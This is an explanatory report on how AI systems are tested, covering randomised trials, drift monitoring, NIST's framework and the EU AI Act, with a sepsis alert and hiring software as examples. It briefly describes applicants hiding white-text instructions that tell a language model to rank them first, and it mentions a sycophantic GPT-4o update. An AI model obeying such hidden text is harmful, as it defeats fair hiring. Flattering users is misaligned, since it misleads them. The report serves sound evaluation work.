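*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) borrows a framework from social science for judging a trial by four questions: whether the difference is larger than chance would produce, whether the AI caused it, whether the outcome measures what it is supposed to, and whether the result would hold for other people and settings. The paper adds a fifth principle, covering transparency and repeatability.

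The size of a trial of the sepsis alert depends largely on which outcome it measures. Suppose 20% of the hospital's sepsis patients die, and the alert would reduce this to 17%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that difference needs about 2,600 sepsis patients in each group. If 2% of patients have sepsis, that means more than 260,000 patients in total. If the outcome is instead the time until the first antibiotic, and the alert shortens it by one hour with a standard deviation of four hours, about 250 sepsis patients in each group are enough. But the hospital's goal is fewer deaths, and time to antibiotics is only an indirect measure of that.

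Both numbers are too low if the hospital assigns whole wards instead of single patients, because patients on the same ward tend to resemble each other. The hospital would probably have to assign whole wards, because a nurse who looks after patients from both groups might learn from the alerts and then watch everyone more closely, which would shrink the measured difference.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes, after trying out a protocol with volunteers, that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes people's work rather than aim for statistical power or a formal test of whether uplift occurred. It also argues that regulators and designers don't currently face a yes-or-no decision that needs a single answer. This is sensible for an early study of laboratory work, where nobody yet knows which outcomes matter. It is less convincing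 for the hospital, which has to decide whether to buy the alert. Descriptions of a few nurses at work could explain why the alert helped or failed to help, but the hospital would still need to know how much difference the alert made.

### Drift and monitoring

A good trial result can go out of date. Drift is a change in performance, or in the conditions behind it, after a system goes into use. The inputs may change, as when a laboratory buys a new analyser that gives slightly higher readings. The share of patients with sepsis may rise in winter. The link between inputs and outcome may change, for example if doctors start ordering a certain blood test for everyone, so an order no longer suggests they are worried about the patient. The seller may also update the model.

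Some of these changes are much easier to detect than others. Suppose the main site sees 1,000 patients a month and normally gets about 50 alerts. Chance would rarely take the monthly total below 29 or above 71, so if a faulty feed doubled the alerts, the hospital would notice within the month.

A fall in sensitivity from 70% to 50% is harder to spot. The site has about 20 sepsis cases a month, so the alert would find 10 of them instead of 14, and the total number of alerts would hardly change. Staff would have to review records to find out who had sepsis. With an equally strict limit for chance variation, they would need about 47 confirmed cases, or more than two months of data, to have even a 50% chance of detecting the fall.

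A successful alert can also appear to get worse. Suppose nurses act on the 140 correct warnings from the original test and prevent 40 of those patients from developing sepsis. The records now show 100 cases among the 500 flagged patients, so the positive predictive value seems to fall from 28% to 20%. Sensitivity seems to fall from 70% to 63%, because 100 of the 160 remaining cases had a warning. If the seller retrained the model on these records, the 40 patients whose sepsis was prevented would be treated as if they had never been at risk.

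The hospital can reduce this problem by also monitoring what nurses did after each alert and how patients fared overall. It could switch the alert off for a random share of patients to get a clean comparison, but that is hard to justify once there is good evidence that the alert saves lives.

Monitoring a chatbot takes more work because there are no alerts to count. The hospital could have doctors review a random sample of conversations every month, and run a fixed, private set of questions after each update. The questions would reveal a change in the model, while the sample could reveal a change in what patients ask. EU law also requires monitoring for some systems. But monitoring finds failures only after they have affected somebody, so it can't replace testing before release.

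### Are trials too slow?

One objection to trials is that AI changes faster than anyone can run them, so even a careful trial measures a product that nobody uses any more. The Swedish trial recruited women in 2021 and 2022 and published its full results in 2026. The second version of Epic's model had been on the market for more than three years when the four-site study appeared. By the time the chatbot study came out, developers had replaced all three of the models it tested.

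The objection is strongest for general chatbots, whose developers can change them at any time. It is much weaker for the sepsis alert, because the hospital can require the seller to keep the same version running until both agree to a change. A newer model isn't much use if nobody knows whether it works on the ward. Old versions can also stay in use for years, as the first Epic model did at more than 100 organisations.

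Trials can be quick. OpenAI's A/B tests of its sycophantic update were quick randomised comparisons, though they were weak because they measured approval instead of benefit. A trial's length usually depends on how long the outcome takes to appear. Cancers that appear between two screenings can't be counted until the second screening is due, however fast the software changes. But a study of whether people choose the right course of action can finish in weeks once it has a protocol and participants.

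Much of the preparation can be reused. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies and describe some of the solutions they are developing, such as standard task libraries and evaluation infrastructure that tracks versions. With these, a researcher could put a new model into an existing study instead of designing another one.

Some findings also still apply after the tested model is replaced. If patients leave out important symptoms when they talk to a chatbot, a developer can work on that problem in later models. The exact size of the effect is less likely to stay the same, so a seller shouldn't cite a trial of one version as proof of how another performs.

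After a small update, the hospital probably doesn't need a new trial. It could rerun the tests on stored records and then let the new version score live patients silently while the old one still raises the alerts. If the two versions flag nearly the same patients at nearly the same times, the trial's result probably still applies. If they often disagree, the hospital should review those cases before switching, and a large change in which patients are flagged would justify another trial.

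## How NIST's guidance uses these tests

The hospital now has a long list of tests it could ask for and no rule for choosing between them. NIST's general guidance is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which a 2020 law directed the agency to write. The framework is voluntary and applies to any AI system in any sector. Organisations can use all of it or only the parts that suit them, so a seller who claims to follow it may have run very few tests.

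The framework has four functions. Govern covers policies, training and responsibility for decisions. Map covers the system's purpose, the people it affects and the consequences of its errors. Under Map, the hospital would decide how many false alarms it would accept to avoid missing one case of sepsis. Measure covers the tests. Manage covers what the organisation does with the results, including whether to go ahead and how to switch the system off if it performs badly. NIST warns that the actions under these headings are not a checklist and need not be done in order.

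### Why "valid and reliable" comes first

NIST lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. It should be valid and reliable, meaning roughly that it does its intended job and keeps doing it. It should also be safe, withstand attacks and recover from them, protect people's privacy, and keep harmful bias under control. The people responsible for it should be open about it and answerable for it, and users should be able to understand how it works and what its output means. NIST's diagram shows "valid and reliable" as the base for the other characteristics, because no system can be trustworthy without it.

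The program that never raises an alert, for example, would do very well on tests of privacy, security and equal error rates, but it would still be useless. It has no training data to leak, an attacker can't suppress its correct warnings because it never gives any, and its sensitivity is zero for every group.

Validity isn't enough for trustworthiness either. NIST counts accurate but opaque systems as undesirable and describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". The characteristics can also conflict. NIST notes that privacy techniques can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, as would happen to group B under differential privacy. A test can measure such a trade-off, but NIST leaves each organisation to decide which side matters more and to set its own risk tolerance. The framework therefore contains no minimum sensitivity or maximum false-positive rate.

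NIST's advice on accuracy is brief but covers most of what the brochure left out when it gave the 96% figure alone. NIST says evaluators should always pair an accuracy measurement with a clearly defined, realistic test set that represents the expected conditions of use, and should document their method. They should also consider false-positive and false-negative rates and how well people and the system work together. Finally, they should demonstrate external validity by showing that the results hold beyond the training conditions.

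The advice is weakest on separate results for different segments of the data, which accuracy measurements "may" include. The other points are all things that evaluators "should" do. A hospital that treated separate results as optional and left them out could miss the sepsis alert's gap in sensitivity between groups A and B. A segment can be a demographic group, but it can also be night shifts or a single ward.

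### The thirteen items in Measure 2

The most detailed requirements for evidence are in Measure 2, which has 13 numbered items. Applied to the sepsis alert, they might look like this:

| Item | What NIST asks for | Evidence about the sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Documentation of test sets, metrics and tools | Where the 10,000 records came from and who labelled them |
| 2.2 | Studies of people that protect the participants and represent the relevant population | A field test that includes night staff as well as keen volunteers |
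| 2.3 | Performance in conditions similar to those of use | A silent run on the hospital's live data |
| 2.4 | Monitoring in use | Monthly alert counts and reviews of missed cases |
| 2.5 | Proof of validity and reliability, with the limits of generalisation | Results from other hospitals, and a list of patients the tests left out, such as newborns |
| 2.6 | Proof of safety, with the remaining risk inside the organisation's tolerance | A check of what nurses see when the data feed stops |
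| 2.7 | Evaluation of security and resilience | Attempts to suppress alerts by altering readings, and a test of recovery |
| 2.8 | Examination of transparency and accountability risks | A record of who chose the threshold and who can change it |
| 2.9 | An explained and validated model, with output interpreted in context | A check that nurses understand what a 30% risk score means |
| 2.10 | Examination of privacy risk | A membership inference attack, or a proven ε |
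| 2.11 | Evaluation of fairness and bias | Error rates for groups A and B, with confidence intervals |
| 2.12 | Assessment of environmental impact | The energy used to train and run the model |
| 2.13 | Evaluation of the tests themselves | A comparison of what the tests predicted with what happened on the wards |

Some items require more than others. Under 2.3, 2.5 and 2.6, the organisation has to demonstrate something about the system. For security, privacy, fairness and environmental impact, it only has to assess the system and document the result. For example, a seller could satisfy 2.10, the privacy item, by recording that an attack had identified 8% of the patients in the training data. Only 2.6 includes a limit on risk, and the organisation chooses that limit.

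The framework covers most of the seven premises behind an accuracy claim. Map includes construct validity and the consequences of errors, and the introduction to Measure recommends measures of uncertainty. The main gap is contamination, which none of the 13 items mentions. A hospital would have to raise it under 2.1 by asking whether any test patients were also in the training data.

Item 2.13 would have been useful to OpenAI, whose standard evaluations looked good just before it released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. An organisation that regularly compares its test results with what happens after release can find out which of its tests are predictive. In 2023, NIST had not yet tested whether following its own framework makes systems measurably more trustworthy, and it left that question to future work.

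### Why builders should not be the only checkers

NIST recommends as a best practice that the people who verify and validate a model be separate from those who build and use it. It says independent review can make testing more effective and reduce internal bias and conflicts of interest.

The seller's engineers have a conflict of interest because they want the product to pass. Even scrupulous engineers can overestimate its performance if they test many versions on the same records and report the best score. Suppose they build 20 versions of the alert, each with a true sensitivity of 70%, and test them all on the same 200 patients with sepsis. If the versions' errors are independent, the best will score about 76% by luck alone. Real versions tend to miss the same patients, so the boost would usually be smaller, but the engineers would still be likely to report too high a figure. A separate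 team that tested only the chosen version on new records would avoid this problem.

Separation also has a drawback. The builders know the model's weaknesses best, and the nurses know the ward, so a checker who talks to neither group will probably design a poor test. Measure 1.3 addresses this by calling for consultation with domain experts, users and affected communities, to the extent that the organisation's risk tolerance requires.

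The same item sets a fairly low bar for independence. Assessors can be outsiders or the seller's own staff, as long as they weren't front-line developers of the system. Internal assessors may catch honest mistakes, but they work for a company that loses money if the product fails. A buyer should therefore ask who ran a test, who paid for it and who could have stopped publication of the results.

### What the 2025 order to revise the framework changes

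The White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. In August 2026, NIST still described a revised version as "in progress". *Measure*, the part of NIST's online playbook that suggests actions for each item, will change only after the framework does.

The effect on fairness testing depends on how broadly NIST interprets the instruction. It most clearly applies to Govern 3, which prioritizes "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes" in managing AI risk, but that provision is mainly about who does the work. Measure 2.11, on evaluating fairness and bias, doesn't mention DEI, and neither does the advice to break down accuracy by segment, so both would remain under a narrow reading. If NIST reads the instruction broadly, it might also rewrite its section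 on fairness, which refers to "equality and equity", and perhaps the item on environmental impact.

Reporting results separately for each group is statistically justified regardless of this wording. If the alert misses half the sepsis cases among patients who don't speak the hospital's main language, its average sensitivity is a bad forecast of its performance at a hospital with many such patients. The wording still matters because a voluntary framework works largely by prompting people to ask questions, and a seller whose product does badly for one group has little reason to raise the subject unprompted.

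### TEVV-Athlon

Organisations can agree with every item in Measure 2 without knowing how to design a test. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026), which promotes its own method for studying AI in use, argues that many policies require TEVV but few organisations can produce deployment-level evidence.

NIST's latest attempt to help is NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft that came out in August as AI 200-2 and was open for comment until 6 October. It gives organisations a method for building their own assessments instead of a standard set of tests. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names the four stages:

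1. Articulate and organize: the organisation states its objectives and arranges the evaluation around them.
2. Define and construct: it decides what to measure and how.
3. Apply and measure: it runs the tests.
4. Synthesize and interrogate: it works out what the results mean for its decision.

The resulting assessment, a "TEVV-Athlon", consists of Events, Tools and Blocks. Events and Tools produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. An Event seems to be an occasion when somebody tests the system, a Tool an instrument for recording or scoring what happens, and a Block a measurable piece of a larger concept.

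The hospital could use this structure to find out whether the sepsis alert helps nurses reach patients sooner. In the first stage, it might decide that the alert has to warn of at least half of all sepsis cases before treatment starts. In the second, it could divide "helps nurses reach patients sooner" into three Blocks and choose an Event and a Tool for each. The third stage might produce these results:

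| Block | Event | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timely warning | Three-month silent run with 3,000 patients | Two doctors' review of patient records | Warning before treatment in 27 of 60 sepsis cases |
| False alarms | The same silent run | The software's alert log | 111 false alarms, or about 1.2 a day |
| Nurses' response | One month of live alerts on half the wards | Timed observation | A prompt visit after 18 of 25 alerts |

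The fourth stage requires judgment from the hospital. The alert gave a timely warning in 45% of cases, below the required half, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 33% to 58%, so the silent run doesn't settle whether the alert meets the requirement. If nurses respond to true and false alerts equally often, only about a third of sepsis patients (45% × 72%) would get a prompt visit because of a timely alert. That estimate could be too high if the observers worked only during the day, because one nurse covers the whole ward at night.

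Marks, a risk consultant, thinks an uncomfortable answer like this may be what managers need. In his experience, organisations become good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. He reports that the draft also discusses Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good one once it becomes a target. For example, tuning the sepsis alert for accuracy makes it miss most cases.

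The same could happen to TEVV-Athlon if auditors ask only whether an organisation has completed all four stages. Marks suggests that managers instead ask what the evaluation was meant to find out, why the evaluators chose those measurements, which assumptions affected the results and what nobody tested. These questions are also useful for reading a seller's report, because the seller may have designed a careful evaluation for a different kind of hospital.

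### The standard that is still an outline

NIST is also trying to start an international standard. Its *Outline* (2025), the source of the four definitions given earlier, is an early step in NIST's "zero drafts" project. Standards bodies usually take a long time to reach consensus, so NIST collects comments from a wide range of people and writes a thorough first draft for those bodies to start from.

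The TEVV draft is still an outline, which NIST published in July 2025 and opened to comments until 12 September. NIST still has to write the full text, revise it through further rounds of comments, and submit it to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the US in the international subcommittee on AI standards, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. INCITS/AI then has to propose the draft, and the subcommittee has to accept it as a project. NIST expects to have no more influence after that than a typical contributor.

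On 30 July 2026, NIST still listed only an outline for TEVV, though the project's other draft, on public documentation for models and datasets, had become a full text that month. The basic vocabulary isn't settled either, since NIST's first request to reviewers of TEVV-Athlon was for comments on its definitions of testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

The planned standard won't prescribe test methods, because NIST thinks they are changing too quickly. It would set out concepts, explain how to derive requirements from an organisation's objectives, and describe what a report should contain. NIST wants reports to cover what the evaluators could and couldn't measure, why they made their choices, how accurate, uncertain and generalisable the results are, which features of the setting affected them, and how the results might change over time.

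### What the commenters wanted

In its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI companies support, objected that the outline refers to both models and systems without defining either. Deployed systems usually add safeguards to a model, so they behave differently from the model alone and need different tests. Some risks also appear only in particular applications. The criticism is fair, because NIST's own example of a security assessment that wrongly covers only the model depends on the distinction.

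The Forum also asked NIST to separate the testing that developers do while building and deploying a system from testing for conformity assessment, which determines whether a product meets set requirements. The methods overlap, but developers test to find and fix faults, so they can reasonably run the same test repeatedly. An assessor needs a finished version and a test that the developer hasn't practised on. The outline mentions conformity assessment as one reason for evaluating a system but doesn't make clear whether the standard will cover it.

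The Forum's largest request was for an appendix on advanced general-purpose AI. It contrasts such systems with a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays, whose inputs, outputs and risks are narrow enough to specify in advance. The sepsis alert is similarly narrow. Nobody can list everything a general chatbot might do, so the specification that verification needs is much harder to write. The Forum wants evaluators of such systems to work with subject experts and, in many cases, to measure marginal risk, which is the risk a system adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. An uplift study makes the same comparison. The technical argument is sound, but the Forum recommends its own reports as a basis for the guidance, and these draw on the practices of the companies that the standard would cover.

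Hugging Face (2025), a company that hosts more than two million public AI models, argued that TEVV is only one of many approaches to evaluation. It listed benchmarking, safety evaluations, measurement of underlying abilities, open-ended exploration and studies of real-world impact as forms of evaluation.

Part of this disagreement is about terminology. Evaluation is the broadest term in NIST's scheme, and it includes a benchmark or an impact study if the evaluators document their criteria and method. Exploration doesn't fit, because someone who uses a chatbot for a week to see what surprises them starts without criteria. Yet they may discover a risk that a later test should measure. A standard that excluded such work could encourage organisations to test only for problems they already know about.

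Hugging Face also asked for more measurement science, including checks for contamination, rules for retiring benchmarks that have become too easy, and accepted thresholds for validity and reliability. NIST's response to all these comments should appear in the full text of the draft.

### Flexibility or comparability

Industry groups mostly favor a loose framework. TechNet (2025), a network of technology executives, praised NIST for helping people design suitable tests "rather than mandating prescriptive TEVV methods", and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted frameworks to stay "agile". Companies have an obvious interest in avoiding fixed tests that their products might fail, but the case for flexibility doesn't depend on their motives, because a test for a sepsis alert would be meaningless for a meal planner, and one that suits a teaching hospital may not suit a small rural one.

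The drawback is that buyers can't compare results. Suppose the alert's seller counts every warning during a patient's stay and reports a sensitivity of 70%. A rival counts only warnings that arrive before treatment and reports 55%. The rival's product looks worse, but under the rival's stricter rule the first product finds only 45% of cases. Both sellers could have followed NIST's framework conscientiously, because it lets each seller choose its own test, including the one that makes its product look best.

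One NIST programme, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), does prioritise comparability. It began in July 2026, and participation is voluntary. AITE evaluates every participant with the same data, metrics and scoring, and keeps the test data in a closed environment, so it should produce fairer rankings than a public benchmark that developers have seen. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the first three tasks use models that combine vision and language to analyse images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. None of these tasks would help a hospital choose a sepsis alert, and AITE tests only models, not the products built around them.

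At the flexible end, NIST's Metrology Center collects metrics and methods, sorts them by the framework's characteristics and endorses none of them. (The Center's page says "SI" because the September 2026 order applies to US agencies generally, though Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, explains that the legal definition of AI hasn't changed.)

A standard could make results much easier to compare without specifying which test to use. If every seller of a sepsis alert had to report the numbers of true and false positives and negatives, the threshold, the time after which a warning no longer counts, and how the test patients were chosen, a hospital could calculate whichever rates it needed and see when two sellers had measured different things. NIST's planned documentation rules would require some of this information, and Hugging Face's proposal for machine-readable reports would make reporting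 and comparing it less work.

Shared pass marks are harder to justify. The right threshold for an alert depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm, and that differs between an intensive care unit with one nurse per patient and a ward with one nurse at night. But buyers in the same sector often have similar needs. NIST's framework already allows for "profiles", which adapt it to a particular use such as hiring. In April 2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page announced plans for a profile on critical infrastructure. A profile for sepsis alerts could define when a warning counts as timely and how doctors should confirm a case, while letting each hospital choose its own threshold.

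## How the EU AI Act uses these tests

The EU will soon require much of the evidence that NIST's voluntary framework covers. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the AI Act, requires companies that sell high-risk AI systems to have "examination, test and validation procedures" for use before, during and after development, though it doesn't use the term TEVV.

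A system can be high-risk for two reasons. The first is that it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment or credit scoring. The second is that it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by an EU law listed in Annex I, such as the one on medical devices, and that law requires an outside assessment. The hospital's sepsis alert would probably be high-risk for the second reason. The duties will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

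Suppose a company sells software that reads applications for office jobs and shortlists the best candidates. This is an Annex III use, so most of the evidence has to come from the seller (the "provider", in the Act's terms) rather than the employer (the "deployer").

### Thresholds before results

The seller tests the software on 2,000 past applications. Experienced recruiters have judged that 400 of the applicants were qualified for the job.

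| | Qualified | Not qualified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted | 320 | 180 | 500 |
| Rejected | 80 | 1,420 | 1,500 |
| Total | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |

*Article 9* of the amended EU AI Act requires the seller to test the system before selling it, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. Suppose the seller had specified beforehand that the software must find at least 75% of qualified applicants. The software would pass, because it found 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 76% to 84%.

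Without a threshold fixed in advance, the seller could choose the most flattering result to report, such as the software's 87% accuracy.

The Act doesn't define a "probabilistic threshold". If the seller had set the threshold at 78%, the measured 80% would be above it, but the true rate could easily be 77%. A careful seller would therefore also decide in advance whether the measured figure or the lower end of the interval has to meet the threshold.

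Under Article 9, these tests are part of a wider risk management process. The seller must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. These risks include those from foreseeable misuse. For example, a busy employer might never look at the 1,500 rejected applications, even if the instructions say that a recruiter should check some of them.

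### Labels, settings and bias

Article 10 sets quality rules for both training and test data. The data must be "sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors". They must also reflect the setting where the system will be used, as far as its purpose requires. Job applications from Ireland, for example, may be a poor test of hiring software for Polish employers.

The seller also has to consider what the data are supposed to measure, which is the problem of construct validity. If the labels recorded who got the job instead of who was qualified, a high score might just mean that the software had learned past recruiters' preferences. Article 10 doesn't mention contamination by name, but the Act defines testing data as data for an "independent evaluation", and the evaluation would hardly be independent if the system had already trained on those data.

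The seller must examine the data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. It must also take steps to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. Fairness metrics can conflict, but the Act doesn't specify which error rates should be equal across groups.

Among the 400 qualified applicants, the software shortlisted 24 of the 40 with a disability (60%) and 296 of the other 360 (82%). The 95% confidence interval for disabled applicants is 45% to 74%, so the software would fail a 75% threshold for this group. The seller passed because it had set a threshold only for applicants as a whole, and Article 9 does not explicitly require one for each group.

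### Using sensitive data to detect bias

The seller can calculate those figures only if it knows which applicants have a disability. That is health data, one of the "special categories" that EU data protection law regulates most strictly, along with data on ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation. Age and sex are not special categories, so the seller can compare results by age or sex under the ordinary rules.

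The Act originally dealt with this in Article 10(5). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, deleted that paragraph and put a wider rule in a new Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems "may exceptionally process special categories of personal data" to the extent "strictly necessary to ensure bias detection and correction". They must meet six conditions, on top of ordinary data protection law:

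- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to find and correct the bias.
- The provider limits re-use of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents and controls it strictly.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
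- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- The provider's records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

Synthetic data would sometimes be enough. The seller could submit pairs of invented applications that are identical except for a year's gap in employment, and see whether the gap lowers an applicant's rank. But the seller would need real data to measure how many disabled applicants have such gaps, and how many of those applicants the software wrongly rejects.

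The ban on sharing makes independent checking harder, because an outside auditor can't take a copy of the data. The seller could instead run the auditor's tests itself, as Amsterdam did for journalists who examined its welfare model. The deletion rule could also mean that a seller that deletes its data after correcting a bias might soon have to collect more. Amsterdam, for example, corrected one bias in training and found a different one in its pilot.

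Article 4a also covers deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The employer can therefore check the software for bias on its own applicants, under the same conditions, if that bias is likely to cause serious harm of the kinds Article 10 covers. But Article 4a "does not create any obligation" for this wider group to look for bias. National Law Review reports that in a joint opinion of January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities wanted such processing to remain strictly necessary, with a clear scope and strong safeguards. The final text kept the strict necessity test.

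### What the seller has to disclose

Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout the system's life. The seller must declare the accuracy level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known circumstances that could affect performance and, "when appropriate, its performance regarding specific persons or groups of persons".

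The words "when appropriate" may let the seller leave out the 60% figure for disabled applicants. The seller has less discretion in the technical documentation it keeps for regulators. *Annex IV* requires that documentation to include the system's accuracy for the specific groups on which the seller intends it to be used. An employer doesn't automatically receive the documentation, so it should ask for the group results before buying.

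The file must also contain "test logs and all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons", so the seller can't file only the report on its best-scoring version. The seller must also explain why its metrics are appropriate, which would be hard if it had chosen plain accuracy. Since the amendment, small and medium-sized companies and slightly larger "small mid-caps" may give this information in a simplified form.

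Article 15 treats accidents and attacks separately, as evaluators do. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, such as a scanned CV with missing words. It must also resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit its weaknesses, for example by tampering with training data or designing an input to cause a mistake.

Job applicants might attack recruitment software by hiding white text on a white page that tells a language model to rank them first. They are authorised to apply, so a lawyer could argue that they are not unauthorised third parties. The more sensible reading is that permission to apply doesn't include permission to manipulate the ranking. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in this article and in the equivalent rules for general-purpose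 models.

### Who checks the evidence

The seller must complete a conformity assessment before putting the software on the market. For most Annex III systems, including recruitment software, the seller does the assessment itself. For other systems, the Act may require an assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated for this work.

| System | Who assesses it |
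|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as recruitment and credit scoring | The provider |
| Biometric systems in Annex III, such as remote face recognition | The provider or a notified body if the provider has applied the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications in full, otherwise a notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires, with the AI Act's requirements added to the assessment |

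Self-assessment follows *Annex VI*. The seller verifies its quality management system, examines its technical documentation, and checks that its development process and monitoring match that documentation. The annex does not require the people doing these checks to be separate from those who built the software, so it is less strict than NIST's advice.

Under *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. If it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it has to run adequate tests of its own. It can also get access to the training and test data. This would help the hospital, which may not be able to inspect the records of the company selling the sepsis system.

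The Act's drafters justified self-assessment partly on the grounds that professional certifiers had more experience with product safety than with other AI risks. That is a fair reason to start cautiously, since an inexperienced assessor could approve a bad test and make it look more credible. But self-assessment gives applicants little protection before the software is released. A regulator can later request the seller's file and fine the company, but only if somebody suspects a problem, and applicants rarely know why software rejected them.

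Products don't always need an outside assessment either. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43, a manufacturer can use that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's requirements for the system.

Notified bodies that already work under product laws may also assess the AI requirements, if authorities have checked certain aspects of their competence and independence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. VDE, a German engineering association, notes an exception for changes that the provider planned and documented in advance.

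### Tests with real applicants

Archived applications can't show how recruiters will use the shortlist, but Article 60 allows the seller to test its software under real conditions before release. The article covers Annex III systems and, since the 2026 changes, most AI in regulated products, so it could also apply to the sepsis alert. Medical device law would still apply to a test of the alert.

The market surveillance authority must approve the seller's testing plan, which sets out the aims, methods, people, places and duration. A test can last up to six months and can be extended once for another six. The seller must be able to reverse or disregard the software's recommendations, which is easy before an employer fills the job but difficult afterwards.

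*Article 61* requires participants to give informed consent, which protects applicants but can distort the results. If people who expect unfair treatment are more likely to refuse, the test will include too few of the applicants whose results matter most. The seller should at least report how many people refused and, where the law allows, how they differed from those who agreed.

### Monitoring after the sale

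Article 72 requires the seller to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, partly because drift can make earlier test results outdated. The amendment removed the Commission's power to impose a binding template for monitoring plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

Recruitment software is especially hard to monitor because employers learn about the people they interview but not about those they reject. If the software rejects 80 qualified applicants, the employer's records may contain no sign of it.

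The seller could ask employers to review a random sample of rejected applications. If recruiters reviewed 150 of the 1,500 and found eight qualified applicants, the best estimate would be 80 among all 1,500, with a 95% confidence interval from about 41 to 153. With 320 qualified applicants on the shortlist, the software's sensitivity could then be from 68% to 89%. A sample that small can't confirm that the software still meets its 75% threshold, but it could reveal that sensitivity had fallen far below it.

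### Why privacy tests come from another law

The Act's high-risk rules don't require a membership inference test or a particular value of ε. Article 15 requires security measures to address "confidentiality attacks", but only "where appropriate".

The main legal reason to test for leaks is data protection law. The amended Act doesn't affect the GDPR, apart from the Act's special rules on matters such as bias detection. A claim by the seller that its model is anonymous, for example, needs evidence that meets the standard in the EDPB's opinion. The GDPR already applies, so the seller can't wait until December 2027 to find out whether its software reveals what applicants wrote.

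### General-purpose models

The recruitment software may be built on a language model from another company. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and stricter ones for those with "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities could cause serious, large-scale harm across the EU. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. These rules began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

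Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and to conduct and document adversarial testing. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack.

A standardised protocol can fail to reflect the state of the art, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. A provider that keeps running the same tests gets comparable results, but some of those tests will probably become useless.

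The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Its safety and security chapter focuses on four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies that sign the chapter agree to run evaluations, which can include benchmarks, red teaming and human uplift studies. They also agree to some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, the kind that Hugging Face wanted NIST to recognise.

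Under the Code, companies' evaluations should be internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. Companies should also try to bring out a model's full abilities, because a weak prompt can make a dangerous model look harmless. Independent outside evaluators should take part unless the model is similar in safety to one that has already gone through the process, or the company has searched and found nobody suitable.

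The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance in some other way. A company can rely on the Code to do so, but according to the amending regulation, codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A harmonised standard would grant one, to the extent that it covers the duties.

These evaluations are of little help to the seller of the recruitment software. A model provider may show that its model is unlikely to help someone build a weapon, but the seller still has to test its own system, because the provider's result doesn't show whether the finished product overlooks disabled applicants.

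### The missing standards

The Act leaves most technical detail to harmonised standards. Companies don't have to follow them, but a company that does is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover. A company that uses another method must describe it in detail in its technical documentation.

The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC have published EN 18286, on quality management. The other standards planned for the Act's high-risk requirements were still in development in October 2026. A published standard creates the legal presumption only once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

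EN 18286 covers how a company organises its work, including who is responsible for testing and how it keeps records. The standard is useful, but a company could follow it carefully and still choose a poor metric or an unrepresentative set of applications.

The draft standard that matters most for test results is prEN 18229, the "trustworthiness framework". It began as a single document, but the drafting committee split it into part 1, on logging, transparency and human oversight, and part 2, on accuracy and robustness. Part 1 could then go ahead while experts are still arguing about how to measure accuracy, but a company that applies only part 1 has not covered Article 15.

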